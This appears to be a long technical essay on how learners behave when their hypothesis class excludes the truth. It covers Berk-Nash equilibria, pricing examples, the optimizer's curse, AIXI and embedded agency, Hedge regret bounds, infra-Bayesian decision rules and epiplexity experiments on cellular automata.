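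A larger class can also remove the problem if it adds the right hypothesis. If the coin learner has a third hypothesis, 0.6, with the same prior as the others, the log odds of 0.6 against 0.5 grow by 0.020 per flip, and the odds reach 18 to 1 after about 145 typical flips. A learner that admits every bias from 0 to 1 would also settle near 0.6, though it would still miss any pattern in the order of the flips.

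## Predicting what it does when it acts on a wrong model

The learners in the previous section only watched a coin, and their beliefs didn't affect how it landed. A learner that acts on its beliefs partly chooses its own data. For example, a shop that charges a high price learns how many people buy at that price, but little about how many would buy at a lower one. The learner's actions therefore affect which hypothesis is closest to the truth, and the hypothesis it favours affects what it does next. Economists have studied this loop since the 1970s and can often predict where it ends.

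### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Suppose that action a leads to outcome y with true probability q(y|a), and that hypothesis h puts this probability at p_h(y|a). If the learner has taken action a in a share σ(a) of all periods, the average divergence of h from the truth over the learner's data is

$$K(h,\sigma)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\big(q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p_h(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

An action that the learner never takes has no weight in this sum, so a hypothesis can be very wrong about that action without changing the sum.

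Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use this weighted divergence to define a resting point. A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Given the belief, every action in the pattern has the highest expected payoff available.
2. The belief puts all its probability on hypotheses that minimise K(h, σ).

Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The name combines Berk's theorem with Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If a learner ends up repeating one action forever, its data from then on are independent draws from one distribution, so its posterior moves to the hypotheses closest to the truth under that action. If another action looked better under all of those hypotheses, the learner would switch.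 However, an equilibrium can exist that the learner never reaches.

A well-specified learner can also get stuck with false beliefs about actions it has never tried, but enough experimenting corrects them. Experimenting isn't enough for a misspecified learner, because its closest hypothesis still depends on how often it takes each action.

### A shop with two prices

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) presents an example that goes back to Nyarko (1991). A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns an average of 68 per period and the high one earns 20. The monopolist instead believes that average sales at price a are α − βa, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. True average sales are 42 − 4a, so the true values of α and β, 42 and 4, are both outside the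 ranges it considers.

The monopolist also assumes normal noise with a fixed variance, so its closest hypothesis is the one that predicts average sales with the smallest squared error, weighting each price by how often the monopolist has charged it.

| Prices charged so far | Closest α and β | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Only 10 | 33 to 37 and 3.1 to 3.5 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
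| 10 in one period out of 36 | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| (Truth) | 42 and 4 | 68 | 20 |

Neither a price of 2 nor a price of 10 is an equilibrium by itself, because a monopolist that has only ever charged one of them expects to earn more at the other and switches to it.

As the share of high-price periods rises, the error at that price counts for more and the best-fitting β rises. When the share reaches 1/36, the closest hypothesis predicts the same revenue at both prices. The monopolist prefers the high price below that share and the low price above it, so it switches between them forever without ever choosing at random, and the share converges to 1/36.

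This costs it 48 in one period out of 36, or about 2% of what it could earn. More data will not stop the mistake. Nyarko showed that a monopolist with a correctly specified model converges to the best price.

### Accurate forecasts and the wrong action

The monopolist could notice that its favoured hypothesis gets sales wrong at both prices. Some misspecified learners have no such mismatch to notice. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a special case of a 2018 model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack. In it, a worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker overrates its ability, never questions that belief, and uses its output to estimate the return.

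Suppose a worker's ability and return are both 1, but it thinks its ability is 2. Effort a reduces its payoff by a²/2, so the best effort equals the return, which is 1. A worker that starts there produces 2 on average. It expected its believed ability plus its effort, 3 in total, times the return, so it concludes that the return is 2/3 and cuts its effort to 2/3. Average output falls to 1.67, from which it infers a return of 0.625, and it cuts its effort again. Its effort settles at about 0.62.

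At that point the worker predicts an average output of 2.62 × 0.62, or 1.62, which is what it gets. Comparing forecasts with data exposes a bad model in a passive learner, but here the two will keep matching however long the worker checks. Only a different level of effort would reveal the problem. For example, at an effort of 1 the worker would predict 1.85 and produce 2.

### When behaviour settles, cycles or depends on the start

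The two examples end differently, so a prediction needs more than the definition of equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) tracks the shares σ over time and proves that the posterior eventually concentrates on hypotheses that nearly minimise K(h, σ) for the shares so far, even if those shares never settle. The record of past actions is then enough to predict the next one.

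After t periods, a new action moves the shares a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way toward itself. In the long run the shares follow

$$\dot\sigma\in B(\sigma)-\sigma$$

where B(σ) contains the mixtures of actions that look best under beliefs about the closest hypotheses for σ. (It is a set because the learner is sometimes indifferent.) In other words, behaviour drifts toward whatever looks best given the record, and acting on that changes the record.

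In one example, an event has a 3/4 chance of happening after the first action and a 1/4 chance after the second, but the learner thinks its action doesn't affect the event. The first action gives a reward of 1 if the event doesn't happen, and the second gives a reward of 1 if it does, so taking either action more often makes the other look better. The learner never settles on one action, but the share of periods in which it takes each converges to one half. It then expects an average reward of 1/2 per period but receives 1/4.

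The shares need not converge either. In another example, the learner has three actions and again doesn't realise that each one shifts the data in a different direction. Data from the first action make the second look best, data from the second make the third look best, and data from the third make the first look best. The shares cycle forever, and each cycle takes longer than the last because each new period changes the shares less than the one before.

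The learner's starting estimate can also affect where it ends up. In another example, the learner estimates a number that in fact equals the share of periods in which it took action 1. It prefers action 1 when its estimate is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 0 otherwise. An estimate below 1/3 therefore tends to fall to 0, while one above 1/3 tends to end up at 2/3. An estimate that starts near 1/3 could end up at either value, depending on early luck.

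Esponda and colleagues also prove that beliefs always converge when the class has one parameter, provided that every mixture of actions has a single closest hypothesis and there are finitely many equilibria. This is because a point moving along a line by a fixed rule cannot cycle. The guarantee does not extend to classes with more parameters. The three-action learner has two free parameters, which is enough for a cycle.

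In 2021, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack published a sharper test for a single action, which applies when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite. The learner settles on the action with high probability from any nearby belief if and only if the action is the unique best choice under every belief about its closest hypotheses. A learner that plans ahead and values information may keep changing its actions where a short-sighted one would settle, because it may see a lasting benefit in experimenting.

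The size of a misspecification doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, shows that when learning is slow, vanishingly small errors in the model can produce extreme failures. In one of its cases, which Esponda and Pouzo summarise, a learner tests its ability by making an effort and seeing whether it succeeds, but it slightly underestimates how often people succeed without effort.

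Suppose the chance of success is a base rate of 0.30 plus effort times ability, and the learner thinks the base rate is 0.29. Its ability is 0.5, and the only other value it considers is 0.6. Once it is nearly sure of its ability, it makes little effort to test it, say 0.05. The true chance of success is then 0.325. The correct ability predicts 0.315 and the inflated one predicts 0.320, so the evidence favours the inflated one. This happens however small the error in the base rate, because the learner's effort keeps falling as it becomes more certain. It ends up believing it has the higher ability, whichever of the two is correct.

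### Learners that choose actions probabilistically

So far the learner has always taken the action that looks best. Many online systems use Thompson sampling instead. They draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior and act as if it were true, which makes them try other actions for as long as they are uncertain. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what such a learner does when it has two actions and two false hypotheses that disagree about which action is best:

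- If each action produces data that favour the hypothesis recommending it, the learner ends up certain of one hypothesis. Chance and the starting odds decide which.
- If one hypothesis fits better under both actions, the learner becomes certain of that one.
- If each action produces data that favour the other hypothesis, the learner never becomes certain. Its beliefs keep fluctuating, and only their long-run distribution settles down.

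Their pricing application shows how the last case arises. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2p at price p, but the seller thinks demand falls by only 1 for each unit increase in price. The seller considers two hypotheses, 12 − p and 8 − p, under which the best prices are 6 and 4. At a price of 6, the hypotheses predict sales of 6 and 2. Actual sales average 3, which favors the second hypothesis and leads the seller to lower the price to 4. There the predictions are 8 and 4, and actual sales average 7, which favors the first hypothesis and leads the seller back to 6. With these numbers, the seller charges each price half the time in the long run and earns 23 on average, whereas always charging 4 would earn 28.

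Dai and colleagues show that this can happen only when the seller underestimates how sensitive buyers are to price. If it overestimates their sensitivity, it settles on one price, which may be wrong.

A larger hypothesis class can also end the fluctuation. If the seller can consider any intercept and always charges the price that looks best, it settles on a price of 5 and earns 25. Its slope is still wrong, but its forecast at that price is exactly right. Both the class and the decision rule differ from the previous case, so the larger class may not be the only cause. With many hypotheses and Thompson sampling, Dai and colleagues expect the learner to eliminate most of them, because the conditions for keeping all of them become harder to meet as their number grows.

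### What more search does

The monopolist and the seller compare two prices, but a system with more compute can compare thousands of plans, even if its beliefs stay the same. Comparing more plans has its own effect, even without feedback between actions and data.

Suppose all the options are worth the same, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the learner picks the option with the highest estimate, which usually has a large positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) introduced the term for this effect. The average overestimate is 0.85 for three options, according to *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), and 2.51 for 100 options, according to a lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta,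 Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives the values for larger searches.

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking option, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1 million | 4.86 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 |

The overestimate grows slowly. Going from 100 options to 10,000 adds 1.3 standard deviations, and another hundredfold increase adds only 1.0.

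So more search under a fixed wrong model selects for that model's errors, but it isn't necessarily harmful. In the example all options are worth the same, so the learner overestimates the value of its choice but is no worse off. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, more search increases both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen option. On average, the best-looking of 100 options seems to be worth 3.5 but is worth 1.8, while the best-looking of 10,000 seems to be worth 5.4 but is worth 2.7.

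Search does harm when the model is much more wrong about some options than about others. Suppose a learner estimates 99% of options perfectly, but its errors on the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. If it compares 10 options, probably none of them has a bad estimate, and the option it chooses is worth about 1.5 on average. With 100 options, this average rises to about 1.7. With 1,000 options, about ten have bad estimates, the highest of these nearly always exceeds every other estimate, and the average value of the chosen option falls to about 0.2. Someone who tested this learner only on searches of 10 to 100 options would have seen it improve with more search.

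All of this happens inside the hypothesis class, because the search ranks options by what the learner's hypotheses predict, and more ranking doesn't add hypotheses. The search can still surprise the designers, since a plan that looks good only under a mistaken model may look bizarre to people with a better one. But it can't find a plan because of an advantage that none of the hypotheses represents. A longer search through the lamp learner's predictions would never favour the late press, which the learner found by trial and error on real scores.

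Real scores can also contain errors when they come from a flawed proxy reward. The same arithmetic then applies to the proxy, and researchers have measured the effect in reward models.

### What shrinks the effect

The numbers in the table are based on the assumptions that the errors are large compared with the real differences between options, independent of one another, and uncorrected. Relaxing any of these assumptions weakens the argument.

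Smith and Winkler find that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and the learner picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the overestimate is 0.07 and the learner is right 98% of the time. A mistake in the original paper's simulation gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the effect look smaller.

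The assumption of independent errors also fits most wrong models poorly. The monopolist computes every estimate from the same α and β, so a mistake in either affects all of them. An error that all the options share cannot change which one looks best. If the errors of any two options have correlation ρ, the average overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it falls by half, to about 1.25 for the best of 100.

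Correlated errors can still be harmful if they grow with distance from the data. The monopolist that had only charged 2 correctly estimated its revenue at 2 but overestimated its revenue at 10 by 80. Its search for a better price led it to 10, where its error was larger.

A learner can also correct its estimates before choosing. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate toward its prior mean, with noisier estimates pulled further. If true values and errors are equally spread out, this halves each estimate's distance from the prior mean, and the estimate for the best-looking of 100 options falls to its true value of 1.8. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, raises the problem of where the learner gets the probability distributions for this calculation. A misspecified learner may get them from the same wrong model. If it assumes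 its errors are half as large as they are, it expects 2.8 from that option and still gets 1.8.

That leaves feedback from the options the learner tries. This feedback helps least when there are far more options than chances to try them, because after each disappointment the learner moves on to the next-best-looking option, which it may overrate nearly as much. The hypothesis class also limits how much feedback can help. When the monopolist tries the high price, it sells 2 units instead of the 10 it expected and revises its beliefs. In the long run, its overestimate of the revenue at that price falls from 80 to 47, but no lower, because no hypothesis in the class fits sales at both prices.

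## Choosing a learner that does not assume the truth is in its class

The monopolist's designers could fix its beliefs by widening the ranges for α and β to include the true values. This doesn't work for a learner that has to model the whole world, because the learner is part of that world. Its designers have to assume that its hypothesis class will always leave something out, and choose a learning rule that works despite this.

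### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. A complete model of that environment would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy and leave no room for anything else.

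A prediction can also change the thing it predicts, so size isn't the only obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can be right, however much effort goes into it. Rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other face a similar problem.

Reflective oracles, introduced in 2015, avoid the paradox by answering at random in exactly these cases. Demski and Garrabrant call them a very general solution to the problem of giving players a grain of truth about each other, but agents built on them need unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still regard the problem as open.

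Demski and Garrabrant grant that the true hypothesis could be short. Emmy might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and both might fit in her head. But she could work out only a few of the consequences, so she couldn't calculate the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, which Bayes' rule requires. The truth would then be in her hypothesis class but outside her effective hypothesis class. More running time would let her derive more consequences, though never all of them.

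### Universal learners and their computable limits

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, is the most ambitious attempt to put everything in the class. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world with a second AIXI in it is outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that any analysis that assumes the truth is in the class does not apply to such a world.

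AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor even when the truth is outside its hypothesis class, because the limit on a Bayesian learner's total log loss doesn't depend on having a true hypothesis. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

To run such a learner, developers have to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. Suppose it tries every program of up to 20 bits, about two million in all, for a million steps each. One round of prediction then takes about two trillion steps, but each hypothesis gets at most a million, so none can simulate the learner step by step. If the developers double the compute, each program can run for two million steps, but a round of prediction takes four trillion, still about two million times as many. The learner can now model some simpler parts of the world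 that it couldn't before, but it still can't simulate copies of itself with the same upgrade, so more compute changes where this kind of learner is misspecified without removing the misspecification.

Some variants of AIXI try to model themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that one built on reflective oracles still needs unbounded computation. Another, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but still requires an optimal policy to be in its class.

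### Runs that double in length

Much simpler worlds can also defeat a Bayesian learner. An example from the literature on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning taken up below, uses a coin that shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. The learner thinks that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, and it starts with every bias equally likely. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule, which puts the probability of heads after h heads in n flips at

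$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This forecast is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and just above 1/3 at the end of every run of tails. The next run always has the opposite outcome and is twice as long, so the forecast swings between these values forever, with each swing taking twice as long as the last.

The learner doesn't converge to a closest hypothesis as it usually would, because the flips don't come from one fixed distribution. The bias that best fits the record also keeps changing. More data doesn't help, and neither does more exact calculation, since Laplace's rule is already exact. The learner has no hypothesis in which the next flip depends on the last one.

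### Competing with the best member of the class

In online learning theory, the learner aims to do almost as well as the best member of its class, rather than to find the truth. The theory treats the class as N experts. In every round, each expert recommends a prediction or an action and then incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert. A learner with low regret achieves its aim whatever process produces the losses.

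The standard method is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. If expert i has a total loss of L_i so far, Hedge gives it a weight proportional to e^(−ηL_i). It then draws an expert at random according to the weights and follows that expert's advice. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the weighting as updating a prior to a posterior. With log loss, this is the same update as Grünwald and van Ommen's, with the likelihood raised to the power η. But with Hedge, the designer can use whatever loss matters to the user, such as the number of errors.

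The random draw is necessary because, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes, an adversary can easily fool a deterministic rule. Suppose the two experts are "always heads" and "always tails". If the adversary can predict the learner's next guess, it can always show the opposite. The learner is then wrong in all T rounds, while the better expert is wrong in at most half of them.

To see what Hedge guarantees, add up e^(−ηL_i) over all experts. The sum starts at N and ends no lower than e^(−ηL*), where L* is the best expert's total loss. In each round, the sum is multiplied by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, says that this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected loss in that round. Multiplying over T rounds and taking logarithms gives

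$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

Some textbooks prove a looser bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, derives √(2T ln N), which is twice as large, and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves that no algorithm can improve on the constant in the tighter bound when T and N are large.

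### When a larger class is worth its price

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152 for 100 experts and 263 for a million. The larger panel has ten thousand times as many experts, but its bound is less than twice as high. If the smaller panel is part of the larger one, the guarantee improves whenever the best of the million experts has a total loss at least 111 lower than the best of the hundred, which is a difference of 1.1 percentage points in error rate.

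| Rounds | Bound, 100 experts | Bound, 1 million experts | Improvement needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 26 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 263 | 0.011 |
| 1 million | 1,517 | 2,628 | 0.0011 |

So a larger class becomes easier to justify as data accumulate. (The comparison is between worst cases. On an ordinary sequence the regret may be much lower for both panels, so the last column is only a guide.)

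For the doubling runs, one extra expert is worth adding. After 1,023 flips, "always tails" has made 341 errors and "always heads" twice as many. The regret bound for these two experts is 19, so the learner is guaranteed at most about 360 expected errors. A third expert that repeats the last flip makes at most 10 errors. Adding it raises the regret bound to 24 but lowers the guaranteed maximum to about 34 expected errors.

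The designer can also give experts unequal starting weights. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) considers an infinite list in which expert k starts with weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The regret relative to expert k then grows roughly as √(T ln k), so adding experts far down the list has very little effect on the regret relative to those near the top. Unequal weights also deal with Grünwald and Langford's endless supply of lucky classifiers. With η = 0.1, the good classifier's 200 errors in 1,000 examples lower its log weight by 20 nats, while the lucky classifier's place on the list lowers its log weight by more than 400.

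The regret bound leaves out the cost of running the experts. Hedge has to look up every expert's loss in every round, so a panel of a million takes ten thousand times as much running time as a panel of a hundred. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013) analyses a learner that can't afford this. It chooses among K actions, observes only the loss of the action it takes, and can consult only M of its N experts per round. Its regret is at most

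$$\sqrt{\frac{2\min(K,M)\,N\ln N}{M}\,T}$$

and no algorithm can do much better. Take two actions, 10,000 rounds and enough compute to consult 100 experts per round. With a panel of 100, the bound is 429. With a panel of a million, it is about 74,000, which is more than anyone could lose in 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is empty. A learner that could consult all million would have a bound of 743. More compute can therefore shrink the cost of misspecification here, provided that it pays for consulting the extra experts as well as storing them. It doesn't remove the misspecification, since the best expert may still be bad.

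Regret is also a weaker standard when actions affect the data. The earlier learner, whose actions each made the other look better, expected 1/2 per period but received 1/4. Going by its record, it would have earned 1/2 by always taking one action, so regret compares it with a reward that no strategy can collect. Hedge's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires the losses to be settled before the learner draws its action. Kosoy and Pathak write that in reinforcement learning, competing with the best strategy in a class usually takes an infeasible amount of data.

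### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but no longer requires it to describe the environment completely. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the online names Diffractor and Vanessa. Their example of a hypothesis is "every other bit is a 0". It specifies half the sequence and leaves the rest open, so it can be true even if the rest is too complicated for the learner to compute.

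Formally, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the statement, and the set has to be convex. (Statisticians call a closed convex set of distributions a credal set.) An ordinary hypothesis is a set with one member. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let a hypothesis M assign a set M(a) to each action a, and define the action's value as its expected reward in the worst case that the set allows:

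$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\,[\,r(a,o)\,]$$

Here o is the outcome and r the reward. A learner that knew M would take the action with the highest value.

One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a robot that works around people. It can describe its own movements with ordinary probabilities, but it has only a set of possibilities for what the people will do. Suppose the robot delivers parcels through either an empty corridor, where it succeeds 70% of the time, or a busy hall. Its hypothesis says only that the success rate in the hall is between 50% and 95% and may change from trip to trip. The robot values each route by its worst case, which is 70% for the corridor and 50% for the hall, so it takes the corridor. A Bayesian that treated every rate in the range as equally likely would expect 72.5% from the hall and go there. If people in the hall then started getting in its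 way, its success rate would drop to 50%.

Suppose the robot also has a second hypothesis, which may or may not be true, that the hall's success rate never falls below 80%. Regret now means the shortfall from what the robot could have secured if it had known the true hypothesis. To keep regret low under both hypotheses, the robot can start with the hall and go back to the corridor if its average in the hall drops clearly below 80%. If the second hypothesis is true, the robot's long-run average will be at least about 0.8. If only the first is true, it will be at least about 0.7, even if the people behave well for a thousand trips and then become obstructive. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy show that a low-regret learner gets at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

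In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved that for some natural classes this kind of regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for Hedge. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning in environments with finitely many states.

### Updating without abandoning a good plan

A learner that updates partway through a task needs slightly more than a set of distributions. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an example in which the learner sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". Its hypothesis allows two environments. In the first, it receives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up. In the second, if the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it receives 0.5 whatever it says.

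Suppose the learner plans to say "tails" after tails, and the coin lands heads. If it considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so they look equally good. Before the flip, however, planning to say "heads" after heads was worth 1 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, while planning to say "tails" after heads was worth 0.5 and 0.75, which is a better worst case. To stick to this second plan, the learner has to remember the reward it would have earned in each environment if the coin had landed tails. The infra-Bayesian update therefore attaches this amount to each distribution and carries it forward.

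*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent that updates this way. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with this kind of uncertainty. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would perform in a complicated world.

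### What a guaranteed minimum leaves open

If hypotheses can be partial, it is easy to include a true one. "Anything can happen in the hall" is true whatever the people do, and combined with the corridor's 70% it still guarantees the robot 0.7. A designer can remove misspecification in the strict sense, without using any compute, by including a hypothesis weak enough to be safe. But a hypothesis that also allowed anything to happen in the corridor would guarantee nothing. Useful guarantees come from specific hypotheses, which can be false.

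Even a useful guarantee is only a minimum. If the true success rate in the hall is 95% and the best hypothesis guarantees 80%, the robot could needlessly fail 15 deliveries in every hundred and still have no regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a learner that knows a hot stove burns. After a run of good luck that no hypothesis explains, its total reward is higher than it could get in the worst case, so it could touch the stove and still meet the guarantee. The paper argues that adding a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything unmodelled doesn't solve this, because the learner can't test a claim about its lifetime average until much of its life is over.

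The same essay gives a reason to prefer partial hypotheses anyway. A low-regret learner may behave absurdly on any sequence that is very unlikely under all its hypotheses. For example, it could choose the worse of two actions for as long as it sees a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. No finite-state model generates this sequence, so a class of complete finite-state models doesn't rule out the absurd behaviour. The partial hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0" does rule it out. If 1s are bad for the learner, an adversary bound by that hypothesis could show them in 67% of positions, while the square-free sequence has them in 61%. The adversary would accept fewer 1s to make the learner choose badly every time, so a learner with low regret under this hypothesis can't have that weakness.

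Neither approach handles irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one environment a first step to the left leads to the best reward forever and a step to the right leads to the worst, while in another the directions are swapped. No strategy has low regret in both, and more computation can't help a learner that considers only these two, because it has no evidence before it moves. Infra-Bayesian theorems exclude such classes. Hedge's measured regret would be low even after a wrong step, since every expert would suffer the same loss from then on.

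### What the worst case costs to compute

Appel and Kosoy's algorithms have good regret bounds but are not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the average outcome to the action. In the simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a region of action-outcome pairs that it treats as possible. It repeats the action with the highest worst-case reward within the region, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside. It never has to learn about possibilities that don't occur. A refined version achieves regret of about √T and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem.

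Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. One change is to let the outcomes range over a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball. In most of the hard cases, finding the best action is hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is hard.

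An infra-Bayesian learner can therefore hold a true and useful hypothesis without being able to act on it. More compute lets it use more specific hypotheses, which support stronger guarantees, and search for actions that achieve those guarantees. In the hard cases, this may help only slightly. If the running time doubles with every added dimension, a thousandfold increase in compute allows about ten more dimensions.

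## Judging whether more compute enlarges the class

An infra-Bayesian learner could use more specific hypotheses with more compute. A neural network has no list of hypotheses to extend, so it is less obvious what extra compute adds. Much of the evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers know the true process and can calculate the best possible forecast.

### The argument from scale

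The case that more compute leads a network beyond its designers' model has five premises:

1. At any budget, there are hypotheses and strategies that the network could represent but does not find or cannot run.
2. A larger model, longer training or more running time brings some of these within reach and puts none out of reach.
3. Training favours whatever scores best among the options within reach.
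4. Some of the newly reachable options score better than the old ones.
5. The designers' model does not grow at the same pace.

If all five hold, extra compute will eventually lead the network to an option its designers did not consider. The argument depends mostly on the claim that compute adds options without removing any. This is nearly true by definition as a claim about what the network could do. A larger network can copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, a longer training run could have stopped earlier, and a system with more running time can answer early.

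As a claim about what the network actually does, it can fail. A longer run usually doesn't stop earlier, and the network it produces may have lost an ability that it had halfway through. Experiments on small networks have found exactly this. (Reinforcement learning raises the further problem of whether it adds strategies or makes rare ones common.)

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. Let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can generate data and calculate its probability within T steps. The best program for data X is the one that gives the shortest total description:

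$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits that its forecasts leave unexplained. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits that P* leaves unexplained, which look random to a learner with that budget.

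Suppose three programs are available for 1,000 bits of data. One guesses at random, one uses a catalogue of recurring shapes, and one runs the true rule step by step.

| Program | Length (bits) | Steps needed | Bits unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Catalogue of shapes | 400 | 10,000 | 200 | 600 |
| True rule | 100 | 1 million | 0 | 100 |

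With a budget of 1,000 steps, the epiplexity is 10 bits. At 10,000 steps it rises to 400, and at a million it falls to 100. The total description never gets longer as the budget grows, because a larger T adds programs to 𝒫_T and removes none, but the best program can get longer or shorter.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. A more rigorous method typically gives values several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the estimated number of bits.

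### Three rules of equal length

One experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that change together at every step. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries defines the whole rule. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

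The experiment used three cellular automaton rules. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. Rule 30 produces output that looks chaotic, and the models made no progress on it. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide, and the loss kept falling slowly throughout training. Estimated epiplexity was low for rules 15 and 30 and high for rule 54.

All three rules are equally short and fully deterministic, so a rule's length does not determine whether a network will find it. The number of steps also matters. In a separate experiment with eight steps of rule 30, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) learned to predict the result as well as possible. Predicting the starting row from the result was harder, and the transformer fell short of the best possible accuracy.

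### When more compute reveals a simpler rule

Finzi and colleagues also trained two kinds of model on rule 54. One predicted the final row directly, and the other, which they call looped, produced the rows in between first. At small compute budgets the direct model did better. Its epiplexity rose with compute, probably because it was learning to recognise more of the moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget the looped model suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, likely because the looped model had learned the true rule and was applying it repeatedly. This explanation is inferred from the loss and description length, not from inspecting the network.

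The learner with less compute needed concepts that nobody had put into the rule, such as shapes and collisions, but the learner with more compute could do without them and used the method that a person who knew the rule would have expected. This is the opposite of what one would naturally assume about scale.

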